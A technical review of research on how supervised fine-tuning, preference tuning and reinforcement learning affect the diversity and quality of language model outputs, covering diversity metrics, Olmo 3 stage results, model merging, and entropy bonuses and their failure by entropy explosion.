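Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, traditionally using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other, without a reward model.

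Base models give very different answers to the same prompt, but many of the answers are bad. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests from real users. When outputs were grouped by meaning, the base model produced 3.15 times as many groups, but the post-trained model's outputs scored 5.95 times higher for quality. The number of groups does not account for quality, so a useless answer can raise it as much as a good one.

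### Counting only outputs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed a score that ignores failures. Effective semantic diversity is the number of different contents among the outputs that pass a quality check, divided by the number of all outputs:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\left|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\}\right|}{K}$$

Here $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are the outputs for one prompt, $S(g)$ is the content of output $g$, and $V(g)$ is 1 if $g$ passes the check and 0 if it fails.

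A post-trained model can produce more distinct working programs than its base model and also repeat itself more. Suppose each model writes eight programs, and the score is the number of distinct behaviors among the programs that run, divided by eight. Two of the base model's programs run, and they do different things, so it scores 2/8, or 0.25. Six of the post-trained model's programs run. Three of these do the same thing and the other three each do something different, so it has four distinct behaviors and scores 4/8, or 0.5. But among the programs that run, the base model's single pair differs, while only 12 of the post-trained model's 15 pairs do.

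The comparison among working programs uses the share of pairs that differ in content, because the number of working programs varies between models. Dividing the number of distinct contents by the number of valid outputs would penalize models with more valid outputs. A model with only three equally likely contents can score at most 3/32 on 32 valid outputs, but could score 3/3 on three. The share of differing pairs doesn't shrink this way. If content $k$ has probability $\pi_k$, the share approaches $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$ as the sample grows, which is 2/3 for this model.

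Shypula and colleagues tested the idea on 108 programming prompts that describe an input but leave the program's purpose open. One prompt, for example, asks for a function that processes up to 30 datasets of four real numbers each. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something for every test input. Two programs have the same content if they return the same outputs on all test inputs, so renaming variables or replacing a loop with recursion does not count as a difference in content.

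The rule can overcount differences in content because Shypula and colleagues compare the type of each returned value as well as the value. A program that returns its results as a list and one that returns the same results as a tuple count as two contents. The standard for validity is also low, since a function that returns its input unchanged would meet it.

The study compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from SFT models on the programming prompts. The numbers are effect sizes, which are differences between averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call anything beyond 0.8 large.

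| Measure | SFT to DPO | SFT to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | 0.51 (not significant) | 3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39 (not significant) | 2.49 |
| Variety in syntax | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| Variety in wording | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |

RL models varied less in wording and syntax but produced a greater variety of valid programs. DPO's gain over SFT in this variety could be due to chance, so the evidence for preference tuning over SFT comes from the RL models. Both kinds of preference-tuned model did clearly better than base models. Embedding distance fell in both columns, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that RL models were less diverse in content.

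When only valid programs were compared, the result for content reversed. The RL models' programs were much less diverse in content than the SFT models' (an effect size of −3.12), while wording and syntax showed no significant difference. The relevant comparison depends on the use. An RL model gives more distinct programs to someone who samples 32 and keeps whatever runs, but more duplicates to someone who keeps sampling until ten programs run.

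### The story results are weaker

For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the overlap in concept and theme between pairs of stories. Each pair contributes $V(g)\,V(g')\,(1 - \text{Sim}(g, g'))$, where $V$ is quality and $\text{Sim}$ is overlap, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that preference-tuned models again had higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models, with an effect size of 1.54.

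The scores for individual models in their appendix don't fit that summary. These are the scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and its post-trained versions from the open Tulu 3 series, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
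| PPO | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

Quality rose by a third between SFT and PPO, but dissimilarity fell by more than half, and the combined score dropped. Effective diversity rose in four of the nine comparisons between an SFT model and its RL version, and fell in the other five. DPO raised it in six of twelve comparisons. Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored below their base models in all six comparisons. It is unclear why the summary and the individual scores disagree, but the programming results are more reliable evidence.

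In stories, unlike in programs, wording became more varied after preference tuning. The effect size is large (1.48), but the change is tiny. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the wording score rose from 98.4 out of 100 after SFT to 98.9 after PPO. When scores are that close to the maximum, a small but consistent difference can have a large effect size.

### Within one prompt or across prompts

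An earlier study and a later benchmark disagree about wording. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and compared its SFT and RLHF versions. They applied each diversity score $D$ in two ways:

$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}\}) \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D(\{y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{N,1}\})$$

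Within-prompt diversity is the diversity of $K = 16$ summaries of one post, averaged over $N = 500$ posts. Across-prompt diversity is calculated on a pool of one summary from each post. The RLHF model scored much lower on both wording and embedding distance within a prompt, but only slightly lower across prompts. A score based on whether summaries imply or contradict one another showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts.

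Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models continue stories. They collected one output per prompt, so they measured diversity only across prompts. Instruction tuning raised diversity in wording and lowered it in syntax and meaning.

The different ways of sampling can't explain why lexical diversity fell in one case and rose in the other. Kirk and colleagues also measured across prompts, and lexical diversity still fell slightly. Karouzos and colleagues measured within prompts for Olmo 3, a family of open models, and found the same split as Guo and colleagues. The sampling scheme does affect the size of the change, because much of the variety in a pooled sample comes from the prompts. Summaries of 500 different posts will differ even if the model would summarize each post the same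 way every time.

Guo and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Kirk and colleagues' because the tasks differ, and Shypula and colleagues' results support this. With the same families of models and the same sampling within prompts, preference tuning lowered variety in wording for programs and raised it for stories. The models' starting point is a less likely explanation. Kirk and colleagues began from SFT and Guo and colleagues mostly from base models, but when Guo and colleagues followed one model, OLMo, through its stages, SFT barely changed diversity in wording and DPO still raised it. The algorithm could matter too, since Kirk and colleagues used PPO, whereas OLMo was tuned with DPO.

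| Study | Comparison | Task | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT to RLHF | Summaries | Falls | Falls on embeddings, unchanged on implication |
| Guo and colleagues | Base to instruct | Stories | Rises | Falls |
| Shypula and colleagues | SFT to RL | Programs | Falls | More valid contents, more repeats among them |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base to final | 15 tasks | Steady or rises | Falls on embeddings |

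Studies also disagree about content diversity because they treat invalid outputs differently. Content diversity rises after post-training only when it is measured by counting valid contents, and that count rises because post-training makes more outputs valid.

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries per prompt from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across prompts, these summaries were at least as diverse as ordinary SFT outputs in wording and embedding distance, so the reward model's scoring alone can't explain the drop under RLHF. Strengthening the RLHF penalty for diverging from the SFT model lowered diversity within prompts instead of restoring it.

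Some comparisons also present lexical diversity as semantic diversity. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B formed an average of 9.26 clusters per question, compared with 3.58 for the instruct version. The paper attributes the base model's score to genuine diversity in its knowledge, but it clusters answers by the word pairs they share, so ten rewordings of one answer could form ten clusters.

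All these scores compare whole responses, so they miss variety within a single response. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares several of these studies, describes one in which aligned models' responses were more similar to each other, but each was longer and covered more perspectives.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers published the model after every stage of post-training, which helps researchers locate where diversity is lost. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, using four scores: length-corrected distinct-n (EAD), embedding distance, the Vendi score, and a score based on implication and contradiction. The versions form three lines that start from the same base model. "Think" models reason at length before they answer, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning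 without SFT or DPO first. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues point to the SFT data, because the Think model imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two other models. The Instruct line, which started from the Think model after SFT and trained on examples from more sources, regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This recovery fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the Instruct data also differed in other ways, such as having no reasoning text.

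*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found strong convergence after SFT, but traces its origin to the base model. Under some prompts, base models already converged on the answers that instruction-tuned models tend to give. In the paper's controlled experiments, SFT reinforced patterns the base model already had and did not add patterns outside its existing distribution. If SFT amplifies existing narrowness in this way, that would limit what better SFT data can achieve.

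In the Olmo 3 study, form and content diverged most clearly in story writing. From the base model to the final Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories out of sixteen to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model's outputs vary in vocabulary but repeat the same content.

The fall in embedding distance supports the second half of that conclusion better than the rise in EAD supports the first. EAD counts repetition within a story as well as between stories. Base models often get stuck repeating a phrase, especially at modest temperatures, and these models could generate up to 32,768 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. Some of the rise in EAD is therefore probably due to the trained model no longer looping, rather than to greater differences in wording among its sixteen stories.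 Although the stories' embeddings were closer after training, the implication-based score stayed above 1 for every model, so the stories still contradicted each other more than they agreed.

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. They measured embedding distance over all sixteen outputs, then over only the correct ones, to see how much of the drop in diversity remained. The share remaining was 83% for following precise formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. In that last set, nearly all the lost diversity was among wrong answers. Because these are distances between texts, they can't show whether a mathematics model has lost solution methods.

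The narrowing among correct answers makes voting less effective. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, and it works only if the samples contain different mistakes. On a set of algebra problems, two Olmo 3 models were each right about 49% of the time on one try. With voting over sixteen samples, the model whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15 percentage points, and the other gained 7.

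Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They report that diversity did not recover on any task when they made the Think models skip their reasoning, but their scores for summaries contradict this. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance was 0.16 with reasoning and 0.32 without it, and the base model's was 0.35. Summary quality also fell sharply without reasoning, so bad summaries may account for most of the recovered distance. On most other tasks, the scores with and without reasoning were close.

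### Merging a model with its earlier self

One could try to combine the variety of base models with the quality of post-trained models. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) did this without further training in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*. A language model processes text through a series of layers. They took layers 1 to $i$ from the post-trained model and the remaining layers, up to $L$, from its base model, and tried every possible $i$. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 ($L = 32$) and Qwen 2.5 ($L = 28$) and sampled ten outputs for each of 500 inputs on four tasks.

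As $i$ grew, embedding distance mostly moved from the base model's level toward the post-trained model's. But the merged model varied more in wording (measured as 1 minus self-BLEU) than either of its parents at 2 of 31 split points for dialogue with Llama 2, and at 25 of 31 for stories.

Sumita and colleagues have partial evidence that the more varied wording is not simply a sign that joining two models damaged the text. When they reversed the order, putting the base model's layers first, wording was less varied at most split points and sometimes less varied than that of either parent, even though the reversed models contain the same kind of mismatch. They also measured quality for translation and summarization, where the merged models mostly offered better combinations of quality and diversity than adjusting temperature did, except on embedding distance with Qwen 2.5, where they did no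 better than the base model at various temperatures. They did not measure quality for stories, where the increase in variety of wording was most widespread.

Sumita and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that early layers matter more for variety in wording and late layers for variety in meaning. Another explanation is that the last layers and the output step, which turns the final layer's result into logits, determine how flat the token probabilities are. The last layers and output step come from the base model in the main setup and from the post-trained model in the reversed one, and base models tend to have flatter probabilities. All models also received plain text without a chat template, which put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. Qwen's post-trained version scored below its base model on quality.

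### Does varied content need varied wording?

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, argues that token-level variation is necessary but not sufficient for varied content. In the paper's experiment, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B each continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times, for up to 64 tokens. Average entropy over the five most likely tokens was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, out of a possible 2.32. Mohammadi concludes that the chat model's low entropy makes it incapable of semantically diverse output.

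In a minimal sense, the claim of necessity is true by definition. Two responses can't differ in content if they are the same text. Information theory makes this exact. Content is determined by the text, so it can't have more entropy than the text has, and the entropy of the text is the sum of the token entropies $H_t$, averaged over the texts the model might write:

$$H(\text{content}) \leq H(\text{text}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

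But the bound is very loose. Choosing among eight equally likely life stories for Steve takes 3 bits, or less than 0.05 bits per token over 64 tokens. The chat model averages 0.96 bits per token, or about 61 bits over 64 tokens, enough for more than a billion billion equally likely stories. So low token entropy doesn't show that the chat model is incapable of varied content, though nearly all of those bits may still come from wording.

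Another of Mohammadi's experiments gives better evidence that the chat model's content had narrowed. Each model invented 100 customers for a coffee machine. The chat model's customers had only three nationalities, were all between 28 and 35 years old, and were nearly all women. The base model's customers had many nationalities, ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70, and were about 80% men. These differences are in content and hardly depend on wording, because changing two words in a profile can change the customer's nationality and age.

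Several results suggest that content can become more varied without more varied wording. In the programming experiment, RL models had less variety in wording and syntax than SFT models but produced a larger number of different valid programs. In the Olmo 3 Think line, the RL stage lowered EAD on nearly all tasks while slightly raising embedding distance on most. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also finds that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of finished outputs.

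Human writing can also vary widely in content but little in form. Among the five kinds of human text that Guo and colleagues measured, news summaries varied the most in meaning but little in vocabulary and syntax. Their meaning varied because each summary covered a different article, and a fairly uniform style was enough to express that variety. Across the models and tasks in the study, the correlation between diversity in wording and diversity in meaning was −0.14.

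## Paying the model for entropy

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the training objective. Developers mostly use it in reinforcement learning, where a policy can concentrate early on a few high-scoring responses and stop sampling others. The bonus discourages this, but a policy can increase its entropy without producing new ideas.

To see why, let $Y$ be the text that the policy writes and $M$ its meaning, and suppose each text has exactly one meaning. Anyone who knows the text then also knows the meaning, so the pair $(Y, M)$ has the same entropy as $Y$ alone. One can also build up the entropy of the pair by choosing the meaning first and the wording second, which gives

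$$H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y \mid M)$$

$H(M)$ is the entropy of the meaning, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is the average entropy of the wording given the meaning. The bonus is $\alpha$ times their sum, so the same increase in either term raises it by the same amount.

A policy can gain far more entropy by varying its wording than by varying its content. Choosing evenly among ten ideas, with one wording for each, gives 3.3 bits of entropy, while twenty tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 give 312 bits. Even in coherent text, twenty free choices between two synonyms add 20 bits, and a policy would need about a million equally likely ideas to get as much from content.

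### Which policy earns the most

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of text $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \alpha \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the total. The derivative, $r(y) - \alpha \ln \pi(y) - \alpha$, must therefore be the same for every text, which means that

$$\pi(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

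Texts with equal rewards get equal probabilities, whatever they mean. The probability of an idea $m$ is the sum over its wordings. If it has $N_m$ wordings that all earn $r_m$, then

$$P(m) \propto N_m \exp\left(\frac{r_m}{\alpha}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{r_m + \alpha \ln N_m}{\alpha}\right)$$

In effect, each idea receives an extra reward of $\alpha \ln N_m$ for having $N_m$ acceptable wordings. Suppose two ideas earn the same reward, but one has 1,000 acceptable wordings and the other has 10. The first gets 1,000/1,010 of the probability, or 99%. The entropy over ideas is then only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A pun works in very few wordings, so the model would produce it far less often than a remark with the same reward that can be paraphrased freely.

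The same formula shows when gibberish takes over. If $N_{\text{gibberish}}$ texts are nonsense and $N_{\text{sensible}}$ are not, the sensible ones keep more than half of the probability only if their reward is higher by at least

$$\alpha \ln \frac{N_{\text{gibberish}}}{N_{\text{sensible}}}$$

Suppose a billion billion of the possible twenty-token texts from a 50,000-token vocabulary make sense. The natural logarithm of the ratio of gibberish to sensible texts is about 175. If a sensible text gets a reward of 1 and gibberish gets 0, $\alpha$ has to stay below 1/175, or about 0.0057. The logarithm grows in proportion to length, so the limit for texts of 1,000 tokens would be about 0.0001.

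### Adding a reference model

The KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, with weight $\beta$, contains an entropy term of its own, because the divergence equals $-H(\pi)$ minus the average of $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The total weight on entropy is therefore $\alpha + \beta$, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

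Among texts with equal rewards, the bonus acts like a temperature of $(\alpha+\beta)/\beta$ on the reference model's probabilities for whole texts. With $\alpha = \beta$ the temperature is 2, and odds of 100 to 1 between two texts shrink to 10 to 1. The bonus keeps these texts in the same order of likelihood, whereas ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately and can change which complete text is most likely.

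The reference model makes gibberish much less attractive, but it doesn't remove the advantage of ideas with many wordings. Suppose the reference model gives each of two ideas a probability of 0.5, and the first has 1,000 equally likely wordings while the second has 10. At temperature 2, the probability of the first idea rises to 0.91. The entropy over texts rises from 7.6 to 9.8 bits, while the entropy over ideas falls from 1 bit to 0.44.

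*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this whole-text temperature and argues for using it. With a KL penalty alone and a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy gives a choice that 80% of people prefer a probability of 99.9999%, whether the choice is between two synonyms or two political opinions. A larger weight on entropy makes the probabilities less extreme in both cases.

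They built the extra entropy weight into DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on human preferences between chatbot answers. They then compared it with an ordinary DPO model at various sampling temperatures, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The new method offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of three quality scores with three diversity scores. It also beat top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling on six of the nine.

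Some of the gain was in content. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship, while the new model varied both. The new model was also more likely than the DPO model to find a correct answer within 128 tries on hard grade-school math problems, although plain DPO did best on easy and medium ones. At the highest temperatures, however, embedding distance kept rising while a judge model rated the content as less diverse.

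Slocum and colleagues say that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. Their model still never wrote mostly nonsense, even at a whole-text temperature of 11. This is probably partly because DPO trains on a fixed set of written answers. The model never samples random tokens during training, so it can't learn how much entropy they would add.

### Bonuses on single tokens

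Reinforcement learning does sample from the policy, and no program can sum over every possible text. Practical bonuses therefore use the token entropies $H_t$ along the sampled responses. For a response of $T$ tokens, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write the usual bonus as

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The entropy bonus is divided by $T$, but the GRPO objective in the same paper divides the reward term by $T$ as well. If responses have similar lengths, the two divisions cancel, and the reward is weighed against $\alpha$ times the sum of all the token entropies. If only the bonus were divided by $T$, it would be small compared with the reward. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of the one in Qwen models, $H_t$ can't exceed 11.9, so at $\alpha = 0.005$ the bonus would be at most 0.06,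 while a correct answer gets a reward of 1.

Practical bonuses also assign credit differently. A standard implementation raises the entropy at each position and treats the preceding text as given. A token therefore gets no credit for allowing more varied wording later, and the 99% in the example with two ideas no longer follows. The bonus favors an idea only if more acceptable next words lead to it. If nine acceptable opening words lead to one idea and one leads to the other, the bonus pushes the split toward 90 to 10.

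The same derivation as before gives $\pi(v) \propto \exp(Q(v)/\alpha)$ at a single position, where $Q(v)$ is the average reward of responses that continue with token $v$. Suppose one token is sensible and 150,000 are junk. The sensible token keeps at least half of the probability only if choosing each junk token instead would lower the average reward by at least $\alpha \ln 150{,}000$. This threshold is 6 percentage points of accuracy at $\alpha = 0.005$ and 1.2 points at $\alpha = 0.001$.

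One stray token in a long solution may well lower the expected reward by less than that, since the model can often continue the solution anyway. Stray tokens can then accumulate until most responses fail. At that stage another one hardly changes the reward, and on problems where every response fails, GRPO gives no reward signal to oppose the bonus. Entropy would probably look stable for a while and then rise sharply.

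### Entropy explosion

Jiang and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with a coefficient of 0.005. Entropy exploded at step 40. Before training, the model had concentrated its first-token probability on a few sensible words. Only a small fraction of later positions had high entropy, typically those with words such as "To", "Once" and "Then", where a solution can take a new direction. After the explosion, the first-token distribution was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, almost every position had high entropy, and the text was largely meaningless.

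With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was only slightly higher with the bonus than without it (44.5% versus 44.2%).

*TRE* (2026) adds that this danger grows with the length of the response. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of derailing the argument, a response of $T$ tokens stays intact with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. Entropy bonuses worked well in Atari games, where a program chooses among about ten actions and a random one is rarely absurd. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that the bonus can fail to help when there are a huge number of possible responses and very few are good.

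A coefficient of 0.001 isn't always safe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this coefficient on only 32 problems from a target subject plus 384 commonsense questions. Entropy exploded late in training, and the model produced incoherent text. The table compares average test scores for several ways of training on the same mix of data.

| Training | Medicine | Physics | Code |
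|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy method | 43.04 | 35.34 | 37.36 |
| Plain entropy bonus | 42.79 | 34.43 | 38.27 |
| Updates on high-entropy tokens only | 42.47 | 36.36 | 40.08 |
| HEAL | 44.67 | 37.20 | 41.28 |

The plain bonus lowered two scores slightly and raised the third. A model that wrote only gibberish could not have scored this well, so either the explosion was partial or the scores come from an earlier point in training.

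HEAL, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, records how entropy rises and falls during each response. A response in the target subject earns an extra point, even if its answer is wrong, when its curve looks more like one from the commonsense questions than like any other in its own subject. The extra point improved accuracy, but the evidence that it increased diversity is weak. To show that the model explored more widely, Liu and colleagues measured the distances between entropy curves, and two responses can contain the same argument even if their curves differ.

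Other results with plain bonuses are mildly positive. In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2026) added a plain entropy bonus to GRPO on Qwen3-4B, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 57.5%. Nearly all the gain came from one competition, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

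### More words, and sometimes more correct answers

The experiments above measured accuracy and entropy, which reveal little about wording. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also measured wording. Its method, DQO, rewards distance between embeddings, and one of its baselines is a token-entropy method by Yao and colleagues. The tests used Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with ten responses per prompt.

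| Task | Training | Distinct-1 | Distinct-4 | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Reward only | 0.24 | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | With entropy term | 0.36 | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| GSM8K | Reward only | 0.09 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | With entropy term | 0.10 | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |

On Dolly, the entropy method had the highest distinct-1 and the lowest quality of all the methods compared. Even its best response out of ten was worse than the best from the model trained on the reward alone. If the added variety had included many good new answers, the best of ten should have been better. The comparison is imperfect because the reward-only model on Dolly was trained with PPO and the entropy method used GRPO.

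On GSM8K, wording changed much less, and the results were better. Accuracy on one try stayed the same, but the chance of at least one correct answer in ten rose by almost five percentage points. The model must have spread its correct answers over more problems, instead of solving some every time and others never. This helps anyone who can check ten answers. The gain doesn't show that the model used more solution methods, because a few different arithmetic errors would have the same effect.

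Differences between the two tasks could explain the contrast. Most GSM8K problems require a short chain of steps, and a response that strays from it usually ends in a wrong number. A response to an instruction such as "suggest a weekend activity" can be worded much more oddly before the reward drops. But two tasks are too few to tell whether this is the reason, and the table doesn't measure diversity of content for this method, since the four diversity scores reported for it all count shared words.

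### Choosing the tokens

If the trouble comes from 150,000 junk tokens at thousands of positions, an obvious remedy is to restrict the bonus to plausible tokens at important positions. Jiang and colleagues do both in a method called SIREN. At each position they keep only the nucleus, as in nucleus sampling, and compute entropy within it. They then apply the bonus only at the positions where this entropy is highest within the response. Finally, they replace the open-ended bonus with a target:

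$$-\alpha\left(\bar{H} - H_0\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the selected positions, and $H_0$ is its value at the start of training. The policy now loses reward if entropy rises too far or if it falls.

SIREN raised average accuracy to 46.1%, from 44.5% with the plain bonus. Accuracy by majority vote rose more, from 49.2% to 54.6%. When Jiang and colleagues removed each part in turn, the target turned out to matter most:

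| Version | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| Without the nucleus | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| Without the choice of positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Without the target | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Target only | 52.3 | 43.6 |

Without the target, entropy grew uncontrollably even at a coefficient of 0.0001, although the bonus still applied only to selected tokens. This is probably because the nucleus depends on the current probabilities. As the distribution flattens, more tokens enter the nucleus, and each added token increases the reward for further flattening.

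The evidence that SIREN makes responses more diverse is indirect. On most benchmarks, SIREN was more likely than the baselines to find a correct answer in many tries, but on AIME 2024 it was slightly less likely than some of them. Its responses were also less predictable under the original model than those of the other trained models, though unusual phrasing would have that effect too.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* likewise computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training. Such restrictions can remove nonsense from the bonus, but the bonus still includes both $H(M)$ and $H(Y \mid M)$. A position where "Then", "Next" and "Now" are equally likely has high entropy, even though all three words may lead to the same calculation. Yang and colleagues note that a model can generate many variations of a solution that follow one high-level strategy.

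### Training on high-entropy tokens alone

In 2025, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues proposed a different use of the same positions, without adding a bonus. They compute the ordinary reward signal but apply it only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, on the theory that these tokens determine the direction a solution takes.

Other groups have since tested the method, with mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it raised scores in physics and code but lowered them slightly in medicine. Jiang and colleagues found that, compared with training on all tokens, it raised majority-voting scores by about a point and lowered average accuracy by about a point. In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on seven benchmarks. The method averaged less than plain GRPO at every size: 12.3 against 14.8 for the smallest model, 24.8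 against 25.1 for the middle one and 45.4 against 46.3 for the largest.

Feng and colleagues warn that training on these tokens alone can also cause an entropy explosion. They explain the risk with a different measure of entropy, $-\log \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, which gives less weight to rare tokens. A small increase in one token's logit lowers this entropy if the token's probability is above $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$ and raises it if the probability is below. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38, so reinforcing the first lowers entropy and reinforcing either of the others raises it. Whether entropy grows therefore depends on which tokens appear in rewarded responses.

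Feng and colleagues instead select the 10% of tokens whose probability distributions differ most from an average over the group of responses. This beat GRPO by 1.6 to 4.4 points overall. The gain was larger with four tries than with one, which they take as a sign of more diverse correct reasoning. They did not compare the solutions themselves, so the extra correct answers could all use familiar methods.

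### Successes and failures

A bonus on token entropy applies equally to correct and incorrect responses. Gu and colleagues separate the two by changing the size of the reward signal. If a share $p$ of the responses to a problem is correct, they set

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{b_+} \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{b_-}$$

Ordinary GRPO has $b_+ = b_- = 0.5$. If one of eight responses is correct, GRPO gives that response a weight of 2.6. Raising $b_+$ to 0.9 increases the weight to 5.8, so a rare success has much more influence on training.

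They began with REINFORCE, an older method in which every correct response counts +1 and every incorrect one −1, and adjusted the two weights separately. On Qwen3-4B, REINFORCE reached an average accuracy of 53.7%. Adjusting only the weight of correct responses raised entropy and brought accuracy to 55.3%. Adjusting only the weight of incorrect ones lowered entropy but still raised accuracy to 54.5%. Entropy was therefore a poor guide to whether training was going well.

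An ordinary entropy bonus also raised entropy, but the model still failed every attempt on about the same share of problems as without the bonus. That share fell when Gu and colleagues gave more weight to rare successes. This is some of the most direct evidence that more randomness at the token level need not lead a model to new solutions.

Their full method uses different exponents for the two sides and reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for GRPO, at about the same entropy. The method needs careful tuning. The best setting was $b_+ = 0.9$ and $b_- = 0.4$, and raising $b_-$ to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 56.6%. Gu and colleagues call the entropy that accompanies success "productive" and the rest "noisy". They assign these labels based on accuracy and don't check whether the productive entropy comes from different solutions or from different ways of writing the same one.

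### Entropy over sentences and meanings

Entropy can also help decide where a model should try a different continuation. In tree-structured sampling, a model writes a complete solution, then returns to selected points in it and writes new continuations from there. Earlier methods often branched at the tokens with the highest entropy. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) found that these tokens cluster in short stretches of text, so most branches start in nearly the same place. Its method instead averages entropy over each sentence and branches at the start of the sentences with the highest averages.

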